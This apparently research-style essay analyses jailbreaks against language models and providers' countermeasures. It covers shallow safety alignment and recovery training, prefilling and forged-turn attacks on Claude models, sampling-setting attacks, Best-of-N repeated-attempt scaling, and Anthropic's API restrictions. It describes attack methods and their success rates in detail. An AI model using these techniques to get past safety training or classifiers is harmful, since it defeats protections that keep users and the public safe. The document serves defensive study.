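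To see where training had changed the models, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Here *P* is the safety-trained model's distribution for the next token and *Q* is the base model's. To take an invented example, suppose that at the first token the safety-trained model refuses with probability 0.99 and the base model with probability 0.3. The divergence is about 1.14. If, twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model carries on with probability 0.98 and the base model with probability 0.99, the divergence is about 0.004, so safety training has made almost no difference at that point. Qi and colleagues measured the actual divergence along harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo had written.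 For both model families, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

They also found that protecting those few tokens preserves most of the safety training. Further training on 100 harmful examples raised the Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated the training with a penalty that kept the first five tokens close to the original model's and only weakly constrained the rest, the rate rose to 4.6%.

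This results from how developers train models. People who write example answers for a model don't start with dangerous instructions and then switch to a refusal partway through. In reinforcement learning, developers score answers that the model generates itself. Once the model opens nearly all its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so training has few chances to penalise the text that would follow one.

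### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tried to fill this gap with examples of an answer that starts badly and then turns into a refusal. Each example has a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, and a refusal *r*. The text doesn't read naturally, since the refusal interrupts a sentence, but it covers the situation that ordinary training misses. They used 256 such examples with the Llama model and mixed in ordinary requests *x′* with the model's own earlier answers *y′*, so that it wouldn't change its behaviour elsewhere. The training minimises

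$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi(y' \mid x')\big]$$

where π is the model's probability, 𝔼 is an average over examples, and α, set to 0.2, is the weight on the safety examples. Half the time *k* was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

The researchers then prefilled the start of a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests:

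| Tokens prefilled | Attack success, original model | Attack success, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Most of the attack's effect comes from the first five prefilled tokens. The original model still resisted more than 40% of the longest prefills, so its safety training did not depend only on the opening words.

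The fix made the model only slightly less helpful in ordinary use. On a standard test, its answers beat a reference model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. But the prefills used to test the fix had the same form as those in the training examples, each being the start of a harmful answer. The low attack success rates might not hold if an attacker who knew about the training wrote a different kind of opening or combined the prefill with a persuasive prompt.

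Recovery training also helped against Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that doesn't use prefilling. GCG uses the model's internals to search for a string that makes a compliant opening likely. Its success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Training has an advantage over an API restriction because it helps however the attacker gets the compliant opening. It is also the only one of the two that can help an open-weight model, since whoever runs the model can write the start of its answer.

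Open-weight models still seem to have had the problem soon after the paper appeared. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that some recent models, such as Llama 3.1, could reject every attempt by GCG and by PAIR, the text-only attack, yet remained "extremely vulnerable" to prefilling. Tests against well-known attacks can therefore miss this weakness. *No Free Lunch* proposes a defence that needs no training, which adds examples to the prompt of answers that start by agreeing and then reverse with "however".

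*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes SEA, a method that steers a model while it generates an answer. In tests with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, SEA spread its effect across the whole answer instead of concentrating it in the first few tokens. SEA too made "However" a likely next word after an agreeable opening.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) treats an early decision as useful and makes it explicit. The model assesses the request, writes down a decision, and then answers accordingly. In this design, the safety-trained model differs most from the untrained one during the assessment and around the decision. This should remove the weakness of relying on a refusal phrase that an attacker can overwrite. But a customer who can prefill a long enough text could presumably write both the assessment and the decision, so the design works best where the provider controls the start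 of the answer.

The SEA and ShallowDefend papers both take the general claim that current models are shallow from Qi and colleagues, so they are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026. Those models may have had far more recovery training than Llama 2.

### What prefilling did to Claude in 2024

Andriushchenko and colleagues combined prefilling with the hand-written template from their other attacks, and also tried prefilling without the template. The prefill was a sentence that agreed to the harmful request, and the attack involved no search. They used the same 50 requests and the same strict GPT-4 grading as for OpenAI's models:

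| Claude model | Template alone, 1 try | Template and prefill, 1 try | Template and prefill, 10 tries | Prefill alone, 1 try | Prefill alone, 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 82% | 100% | 72% | 80% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 92% | 100% | 30% | 68% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 14% | 64% | 16% | 54% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 96% | 100% | 64% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 98% | 100% | 34% | 80% |
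| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 76% | 100% | 64% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 100% | 100% | 36% | 66% |

Each row compares one model with and without prefilling. The template alone almost never worked on the three Claude 3 models, but it nearly always worked once the researchers added a prefill. On Claude 2.0, prefilling added nothing on the first try because the template already worked. Prefilling alone was usually less reliable than the combination. This fits the equation above, since the prefill deals with the first factor and the template raises the chance that the model continues.

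The figures for Claude 2.1 need the most caution. The attack's success rate reached 100% only after 100 tries, and the researchers found that GPT-4, acting as the grader, often counted harmless answers as successes. In their examples, Claude 2.1 agreed to help and copied the template's numbered steps but left them empty. A simple rule-based grader made the same mistake.

The two graders also disagreed about prefilling without the template. For Claude 3 Haiku with ten tries, GPT-4 counted 98% of requests as successes, while the rule-based grader counted only 32%. They agreed more closely when the attack combined the template and the prefill (100% and 90%), so those results are more trustworthy.

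These results are dated because Anthropic has retired at least six of the seven models from its API, and all seven came well before Claude Opus 4.5, the top Opus model when prefilling ended. Newer models may react differently to words they didn't write. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, found that some frontier models can detect text that someone else has inserted into their side of a conversation.

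### From recommended technique to error message

Anthropic once recommended prefilling to its customers as a way to control the format of an answer. Here is how its API changed after Andriushchenko and colleagues published their attack in April 2024, according to Anthropic's release notes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 15, 2025 | Customers can prefill Claude's answer when using tools |
| November 14, 2025 | Structured outputs become available for testing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 |
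| January 29, 2026 | Structured outputs leave testing on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 |
| February 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 launches without prefilling |
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launch, and prefilling them causes an error |
| September 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 launch, and forced tool use causes an error |

The first entry shows that Anthropic made prefilling available in more situations after the attack was published, rather than withdrawing it. Nine months after the paper came out, the company told developers that they could now "put words in Claude's mouth" while using tools. Anthropic almost certainly knew about the attack by then, since Andriushchenko and colleagues thank it for giving them free access to Claude for their tests.

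An early exception came in February 2025, when Anthropic introduced extended thinking with Claude Sonnet 3.7. The feature was optional, and prefilling worked only when it was off. A customer's opening words have no natural place in an answer that begins with reasoning.

### Anthropic's reason

In its release notes for Opus 4.6, Anthropic said only that the model doesn't support prefilling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, adds that developers can no longer start an answer for Claude to continue, and that this mechanism "was a significant avenue for misuse in prior models".

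Anthropic described the removal as part of an API change and didn't say that misuse was the cause. But it mentioned the removal alongside misuse in a summary of its main safety findings, so misuse probably played a part in the decision. The grade for prefilling attacks in general is "confirmed".

The claim that the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues prompted the removal is graded only "plausible from timing and fit". Anthropic doesn't name their paper, and 22 months passed between the attack and the removal. The company may have been responding to misuse it saw among its own customers. The phrase "avenue for misuse" fits that explanation at least as well as it fits a response to published research.

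Prefilling's existing conflict with extended thinking could be a different explanation for its removal. Thinking is always on in Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the 2025 rule would have ruled out prefilling on them even if nobody had ever misused it. But customers could use Opus 4.6 without extended thinking. Anthropic had allowed prefilling for such requests on earlier models and chose not to on this one. The misuse explanation is therefore most useful for Opus 4.6, and may add little for the models that came after it.

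Customers' need for a substitute could also explain the long delay. Many used prefilling to get clean JSON, and removing it before they had another way to do this would have broken their programs. Structured outputs, which gave them one, left testing one week before Opus 4.6 came out. This explanation is compatible with the misuse explanation, since a company can want to remove a risky feature but wait until it has a replacement.

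The release notes for February 5, 2026 contained no sign of a safety motive, but the system card for the same model mentioned misuse. Anthropic's failure to explain why Haiku 5.5 rejects prefills is therefore very weak evidence about its motive.

### Forced tool use

Seven months after it first removed prefilling, Anthropic withdrew a related control, forced tool use, which let customers require a call to any of their tools or to one particular tool. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 return an error for both settings. Opus 5.5 does too, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, although Opus 5 accepted them.

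Forced tool use, like a prefill, stops the model from opening with a refusal in plain text. A provider could even implement it with a prefill. The server would write the opening of a tool call into Claude's turn, and the model would fill in the details. The customer would choose the tool but not the server's exact wording.

It's unclear whether Anthropic built forced tool use this way. In its notes on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, it doesn't describe the mechanism or explain why it withdrew the setting. Opus 5.5 lost forced tool use at the same time as the option to turn thinking off, which is some evidence that it did. If the server forced a tool call by prefilling it, the call would have had the same problem as any other prefill on a model that always reasons first.

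The Fable models fit this less well. Thinking was always on in Fable 5 from its launch in June 2026. Anthropic listed prefilling as unsupported on Fable 5 but not forced tool use, which it first announced as unsupported three months later, on Fable 5.1. A server can also force a tool call without a prefill, by allowing only tokens that belong to such a call. The timing is therefore consistent with an internal prefill but doesn't prove there was one.

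The claim that an attack prompted this change is graded "no evidence", because Anthropic has not mentioned misuse in connection with forced tool use and the attacks described here did not rely on it. A better guess is that forced tool use conflicts with reasoning, since a model that has just concluded it needs no tool would still have to call one.

### Structured outputs as the replacement

A prefilled brace made Claude start with JSON but did not ensure that the rest was correct. Structured outputs constrain the whole answer to the customer's schema. Anthropic's release notes mention compiling grammars, which suggests the usual method, in which the server turns the schema into rules and, at each step, discards every token that would break them.

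In the toy vocabulary from the first section, A, B and C had probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the schema doesn't allow A at some point, the server removes it and rescales B and C to 0.73 and 0.27. This resembles a logit bias of −100 on A, except that the server chooses which tokens to rule out and updates the list after every token.

This works better than prefilling for customers who want valid data, because the model can't leave out a required field or add text around the data. Anthropic also offers strict tool use, which makes the inputs in a tool call match the tool's schema.

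Strict tool use doesn't fully replace forced tool use, however, because it only guarantees the form of a call if Claude makes one. To get Claude to call a tool instead of replying in text, Anthropic advises customers to state in the prompt when the tool applies. Claude may not follow that instruction, whereas forced tool use guaranteed a call.

Some uses of prefilling have no equivalent either. Customers who kept Claude in a role by starting every answer with a character's name now have to ask for this in the prompt, and Claude may not comply. Those who wanted Claude to continue a half-finished paragraph have to paste it into the request and ask for a continuation, and Claude may rephrase the paragraph or add an introduction. This loss of control is inconvenient for these customers but not disastrous.

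The replacement gives customers much less influence over what Claude writes. They can dictate the structure of the answer, but the model still writes the contents of a free-text field and can refuse there. Customers still control some of the wording, because the names they write in the schema also appear in the answer. A schema also keeps the model from opening with its usual refusal phrase. Measuring how much an attacker could gain from this would require a separate experiment, ideally one that ran the same requests on the same model with and without a schema.

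### What the block closes

On the models that reject prefills, an attacker can no longer make Claude continue a sentence it didn't start. The attack required only one extra line in the request, with no search and no access to another model, so removing it should hinder unskilled attackers most.

It is less clear how much the block hinders attackers who adapt. Nobody outside Anthropic can run Opus 4.6 with prefilling switched back on, and the company gave no success rates when it announced the change. The best available substitute is the 2024 data. Besides the prefill, Andriushchenko and colleagues had another way into Claude, the string that they found with GPT-4's log probabilities. With ten tries per request, and with the template divided between the system prompt and the user's message, the two attacks compare as follows:

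| Claude model | Template and borrowed string | Template and prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 52% | 100% |
| Claude 2.0 | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 90% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |

If Anthropic had blocked prefilling in 2024, an attacker using the borrowed string would have succeeded almost as often on four of the seven models. On Claude 3 Opus, the attacker would have gone from complete success to complete failure. Claude 2.1 might show a similar effect, but the grading there is too unreliable to say how large. The block's value depended on how well a model resisted other attacks. It would have made little difference on models with several weaknesses, but prefilling was the only attack in this study that worked on Claude 3 Opus.

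This pattern gives some reason to think that the block is more useful now than it would have been in 2024, if newer models resist ordinary prompts better. It also supports Anthropic's description of prefilling as a significant route to misuse. But the researchers tested only a few alternatives, and a different text-only attack might also have worked on Claude 3 Opus.

### Forged earlier turns

Anthropic blocked the method it calls partial-turn prefill but left open a related one, which it calls full-turn prefill. With each API request, the customer's program supplies the whole conversation so far, including Claude's earlier answers. A customer can invent an earlier exchange in which Claude agreed to help with something harmful, and then ask for more. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.6 is still vulnerable to this method, though less so than other models.

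Shallow alignment suggests that a forged turn should be a weaker attack than a partial-turn prefill. With a partial-turn prefill, the model continues from the middle of a compliant answer, beyond the point where safety training has most of its effect. After a forged turn, the model starts a new answer and generates the first words itself, so safety training can act on them as usual. The forged exchange can still make compliance more likely by setting an example.

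A general ban on edited history would be hard to enforce without harming ordinary customers. Programs have good reasons to change a conversation, such as replacing a long exchange with a summary or moving it from another model. Opus 5.5 checks whether anything before a returned thinking block has changed, but a forged history can leave such blocks out. Anthropic lets conversations from other models continue after dropping thinking blocks that Opus 5.5 can't read, so the API evidently accepts earlier answers without usable reasoning.

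Attackers may also not need the newest Claude. They can still write the start of the answer on an older Claude model that accepts prefills, or on an open-weight model.

For its newest models, Anthropic has added safety classifiers, which are separate programs that look for harmful content. They check requests to Fable 5 and its answers as it generates them, and Opus 5.5 has classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. A classifier can stop an answer partway through, even if the model has started to comply, so it would catch some of what a prefill or a forged turn gets past the model's own refusals. On the topics the classifiers cover, blocking prefills is therefore one of several defences. Andriushchenko and colleagues thought that attackers could also use prefilling against such detectors, but didn't test this. For harmful requests on other topics, the model's own refusals matter more, and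 so does a customer's ability to choose the first words of its answer.

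## Temperature, top-p and top-k sampling

Sampling controls give an attacker much less influence over an answer than prefilling does, because they only change the odds of each word. Even so, researchers built a jailbreak in 2023 using only these controls, and Anthropic no longer lets customers change them on its newest models.

### An attack that changed only the settings

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues sent harmful requests without rewording them and varied only the sampling settings. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), they drew eight answers at each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 answers per request. One model then picked the answer that looked most harmful, and a second model judged whether it counted as a success. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight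 model, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for GCG, the attack that uses a model's internals to search for a string.

That comparison was unfair to GCG, which had only one answer per request. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With *p* at only 1%, 392 attempts succeed at least once 98% of the time.

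To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B Llama 2 chat models. They used the original 100 requests, drew 49 answers at every setting, and tested temperatures up to 2, while the original study stopped at 1. A single answer succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly all settings, except at the highest temperatures. But the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, top-k and top-p.

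A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose at a low temperature the model always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and never answers the other 80. The success rate is 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. At a higher temperature, the model answers the first 20 requests 80% of the time and the other 80 requests 5% of the time. One try per request still succeeds 20% of the time on average, but with 49 tries per request, about 94% of the requests are answered at least once.

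The settings therefore helped the attacker mainly by making it worthwhile to repeat a request. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times at temperature 2, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported an 88% success rate on the same model for the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, though it used a different judge. The 83% figure probably overstates the danger because some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

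### Later tests

Studies from 2026 mostly find that jailbreaks work somewhat better at higher temperatures, but the size of the effect varies a lot. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), the success rate of Andriushchenko's attack rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) compares temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and finds that success rose with temperature for most models, but that some were much more sensitive than others.

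Reasoning models may have the same weakness. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tests a safety-training method on two of them. Attack success rose steeply above a temperature of 0.8 on WildJailbreak, the harder of two test sets. Raising top-p or top-k also increased attack success, but by less.

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found that the target model's temperature had no consistent effect on how often attacks succeeded. It tested four attacks on five open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 raised or lowered the success rate by at most 18 percentage points, although the largest model became mildly easier to attack. The test set contained only 10 requests, so one changed result could move the rate by 10 points, and the study could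 easily have missed a moderate effect.

Top-k and top-p can differ sharply when a model is very likely to refuse. Suppose the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.995. With top-p at 0.99, the server keeps only that word, but with top-k at 5 it also keeps four others, however unlikely they are. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) describes a search for harmful answers that Llama 3.1 8B could give under each setting. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time with top-k, at every value of *k* tested, and notably less often with top-p. The answers it found are possible, but an ordinary customer might have to sample for a very long time to get one.

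### Anthropic's narrowing of the controls

Anthropic restricted the three controls in steps over about a year:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 5, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 doesn't accept temperature and top-p in the same request |
| April 16, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 launches and rejects non-default values of temperature, top-p and top-k |
| May 28, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 launches with the same rule |
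| June 30, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 launches with the same rule |
| August 20, 2026 | Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Python library drops all three settings |

In its release notes for Opus 4.7, Anthropic warned of breaking changes but didn't list them, and some developers found out about them from an error. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported the error "temperature is deprecated for this model", which appeared because Cursor was still sending a temperature with each request. (Bedrock is Amazon's service for running other companies' models.) Cursor's staff called this a bug in their product and later fixed it. Another user wrote that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the model still accepted the sampling settings at their default values.

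Customers who reach Opus 4.7 through a gateway may see no error. OpenRouter says that it ignores the three settings on this model and that the request still succeeds. This keeps old programs running, but a researcher who asks for temperature 0 could publish results without realising that the model ran at 1.

The change to the Python library affects convenience more than access. The library only helps a customer's program write requests, while Anthropic's servers accept or reject the settings in them. A customer using an older model that still allows a lower temperature could presumably keep using an earlier version of the library or write the request by hand.

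Google has been less strict. It advises customers to leave the temperature at 1.0 on Gemini 3 and later models, but Gemini 3, at least, still accepts other values, so an attacker can ignore the advice.

### Whether attacks prompted the changes

Anthropic gave no reason for any of the five steps in its release notes, though it did explain two earlier changes to default values. In February 2025, it raised the default temperature for new prompts in its Console, a website for developers, from 0 to 1 to match the API. In May 2025, it changed the default top-p to improve answers.

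The attacks predate Anthropic's restriction, but the restriction is poorly suited to stopping them. Claude's temperature has never gone above 1, which is also the default. By requiring the default, Anthropic removed the lower temperatures, which mostly make jailbreaks harder, and kept the value that tends to suit attackers best. A company trying to stop attacks that rely on randomness would more naturally have fixed the temperature at 0. OpenAI's reasoning models are also fixed at 1, and Google recommends the same value.

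Anthropic also had good reason to know that temperature mattered little to one of the best-known attacks of this kind. Three of its researchers co-wrote *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which tested the attack at both temperatures 16 months before Opus 4.7 came out.

The security argument for fixing top-p is slightly better, because an attacker can no longer raise it above the default to bring back very unlikely words. In the example of the high-probability refusal, a top-p of 0.99 removes every opening except the refusal, so resending the prompt would never produce a different first word. With top-p at 1, the other openings would together appear about once in 200 tries. But an attacker can get a similar result by rewording the prompt until a refusal is less likely.

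The link between these attacks and Anthropic's restrictions is therefore graded "no evidence". The link to Google's advice gets the same grade, because Google doesn't appear to have connected that advice to attacks.

Reasoning only partly explains the rule. A model trained to reason at one temperature may work badly at others, and Anthropic introduced the rule on Sonnet 5 together with reasoning that is on by default. But according to OpenRouter, reasoning on Opus 4.7 is optional, and the rule applies either way. OpenAI, by contrast, allows the controls on some models when the customer turns reasoning off.

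Anthropic may have wanted fewer settings. It also removed fixed reasoning budgets from Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, so customers now use the effort setting instead. The watermark that Anthropic announced in August 2026 may also be a reason, because it depends on how the server picks each word.

### Repeated attempts at fixed settings

As long as the temperature is above 0, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. An attacker who can't change the settings can still keep trying. The formula above gives the number of attempts needed:

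| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts for a 50% chance of success | Attempts for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

If each attempt has a small probability *p* of succeeding, an attacker needs about 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. A provider that makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed therefore makes the attacker try ten times as many times.

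Hughes and colleagues tested how far this approach goes. Their attack, Best-of-N, makes random changes to a request each time, such as scrambling letters within words, switching capitals or replacing characters. It doesn't learn from earlier failures and doesn't need log probabilities. They used 159 harmful requests, kept the temperature at 1, and allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request:

| Model | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
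|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 78% |

Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, without changing the wording, worked for 0.6% of requests. The researchers checked every apparent success by hand. They counted incomplete answers that contained relevant information, though they say most of the answers they counted were comprehensive.

The manual check matters because a grader's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000, after 3,000 attempts at each request it will flag at least one refusal for 95% of requests, even if the model never complied. Monteuuis and colleagues found that reported success rates fell by 12 to 24 points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one.

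Hughes and colleagues then ran the attack at temperature 0. On the text models, the success rate after 10,000 attempts fell by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 percentage points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Most of the variation the attack needs comes from changing the prompt, so fixing the temperature at 0 would block only part of the attack. With 500 attempts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, changing the prompt gave a success rate of 24%, compared with about 7% for resending it unchanged.

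Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, offers a model of why temperature matters less when the prompt varies. One attempt at temperature *T* succeeds with probability

$$p = e^{-\alpha - \eta/T}$$

where α is the model's basic resistance to the request and η is an extra barrier that differs for each altered version of the prompt. Take α = 2. For a version with η = 3, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the probability from 0.67% to 0.03%, a factor of 20. But an attacker who tries many versions will find some with almost no extra barrier, and temperature hardly affects those. If η follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the average probability falls only from 6.8% to 4.5%.

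Biroli tested the formula on five open-weight models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters. Most tests added noise to the models' internal representation of the prompt, which an API customer can't do, although the formula also held for changes to individual characters. It also fails at a temperature of exactly 0, where it predicts almost no successes but Hughes and colleagues found many.

### Predicting success at larger numbers

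The formula for *N* attempts applies to a single request. In a set of requests, some are much harder than others, so the success rate rises quickly as the easy ones succeed, then more slowly. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to this curve. They used only the first 1,000 attempts to predict the text models' success rates at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a similar law by assuming that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If *S*(*n*) is the success rate after *n* attempts, then for large numbers

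$$S(N) \approx 1 - \big(1 - S(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

The exponent *a* depends on how many very hard requests there are. If 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and *a* is 0.4, the formula predicts 76% after 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 points.

Biroli disputes that the exponent is constant. In Biroli's model, it rises slowly as the number of attempts grows, so a fixed power law would underestimate success at very large numbers of attempts. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were indeed too low for the models that were easiest to attack. The disagreement matters little for a forecast from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts but could matter for a much longer one.

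A test that allows one attempt per request can rank attacks wrongly. On GPT-4.1 mini, Feng and colleagues found that random changes to the prompt did worse than another attack on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. A provider that checked a restriction with single attempts could therefore miss the attack that improves most with repeated attempts.

Attackers can also combine methods to need fewer attempts. Hughes and colleagues filled the conversation with forged exchanges in which the model had complied with harmful requests, like the forged turns Anthropic's API still accepts. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the forged exchanges alone worked for only 6.3% of requests, but adding them to Best-of-N cut the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

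### Rate limits and monitoring

A provider can hinder repeated attempts by lowering *p*, the chance that each attempt succeeds, or by limiting *N*, the number of attempts. Fixed sampling settings affect only *p*, and the evidence suggests that their effect is small. Rate limits and monitoring can restrict *N*.

Ordinary rate limits probably don't restrict repeated attempts enough. At a hypothetical limit of 50 requests a minute, 300 attempts take six minutes and 10,000 take less than three and a half hours. A limit low enough to stop this would also make the API useless to most businesses. In June 2026, Anthropic instead raised rate limits across the Claude API and said that no organisation would get a lower limit than before.

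Monitoring looks more promising, because a provider can respond to what the requests contain. Suppose a provider suspends an account after 50 attempts that it recognises as harmful. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would then succeed about 40% of the time instead of almost always, and one with a 0.1% chance would succeed 5% of the time. Attackers would need more accounts to keep trying, and to stop them the provider would have to recognise that the accounts belong to the same person.

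Classifiers can lower *p* as well. If a classifier catches 90% of the model's harmful answers, a 1% chance of getting one through becomes 0.1%, and the attacker needs about 3,000 attempts instead of 300. This assumes that the classifier is equally likely to catch each harmful answer. An attacker who finds wording that it reliably misses still needs only about 300 attempts.

Anthropic has some measures that could help counter repeated attempts. It runs classifiers on Fable 5 and requires 30-day data retention for the model. The retained data would let Anthropic look for repeated attempts afterward, although the release notes don't give that as the purpose. On Opus 5.5, requests that a classifier declines count against the customer's rate limit, so an attacker's failed attempts use up that limit even when Anthropic doesn't charge for them.

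Nobody appears to have published a test of Best-of-N against a provider that counts suspicious requests and suspends accounts. Hughes and colleagues tested it on a version of Llama 3 8B protected by circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. The attack still succeeded on 52% of requests. But circuit breaking treats each attempt separately, so even 9,999 failures don't prevent an attacker from trying again.

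## Protection against distillation and the locking of reasoning

Providers may have imposed some of the restrictions described so far to stop competitors from copying their models rather than to stop jailbreaks, though for most of them this is only a possible motive. In 2026, however, Anthropic limited how customers can read and reuse Claude's reasoning, and said it did so to hinder distillation.

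### What a copier learns from probabilities and from text

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". At each position in a text, the teacher gives token *i* a probability *P*(*i*) and the student gives it *Q*(*i*). A copier who can see all the teacher's probabilities can train the student to minimise the cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_i P(i) \ln Q(i)$$

which is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A copier who sees only the token that the teacher wrote, *s*, minimises −ln *Q*(*s*) instead. If the teacher samples at temperature 1, it writes token *i* with probability *P*(*i*), so the average of the second quantity over many samples equals the first. Text alone therefore teaches the student the same thing in the end, but with much more noise.

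The toy vocabulary from the first section shows how much noise. The teacher gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the student starts at one third for each. A training step moves each of the student's logits in proportion to these numbers:

| What the copier sees | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three probabilities | +0.33 | −0.09 | −0.24 |
| The token A (67% of the time) | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
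| The token B (24% of the time) | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| The token C (9% of the time) | −0.33 | −0.33 | +0.67 |

With the full probabilities, one training step moves every token's probability in the right direction by the right amount. With a single sample, the step is less accurate. When the sample is A, the step pushes B and C down equally, although the teacher gives B nearly three times the probability of C. A third of the time, the sample is B or C, and the step wrongly pushes A down. To estimate A's probability to within about one percentage point, the copier would need about 2,200 samples at this one position.

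The practical advantage of log probabilities is smaller than that figure suggests. A student model learns from millions of positions, and much of the noise cancels out across similar ones, so it doesn't need an accurate distribution at each. Log probabilities are also harder to use than plain text when the two models divide text into different tokens, as models from rival companies usually do, because any student can train on text.

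A teacher's written-out reasoning can matter more than its probabilities. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, shows Claude finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Claude divides 1071 by 462, then 462 by the remainder, 147, and then 147 by the next remainder, 21, which divides it exactly and is therefore the answer. A student trained only on the answer can imitate it by memorising one number, while a student trained on the steps could learn a method that works for any two numbers.

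Log probabilities for the answer would add very little in this case. Once the teacher has worked out that the answer is 21, it gives "21" a probability close to 1, so the full distribution tells the student hardly more than the token does. For a model that reasons first, a provider worried about copying therefore has more to gain from hiding the reasoning than from hiding the probabilities of a short answer. (A long answer in prose is different, because many of its words could have been others.)

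### The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI described

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, the company accused three Chinese AI developers of using Claude to train their own models:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities that Anthropic says it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and rewording politically sensitive queries to avoid censorship |
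| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic says the three developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which works out at roughly 700 exchanges per account, as many as many ordinary customers send. According to Anthropic, the developers bought access through services that resold Claude and replaced each banned account with a new one. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

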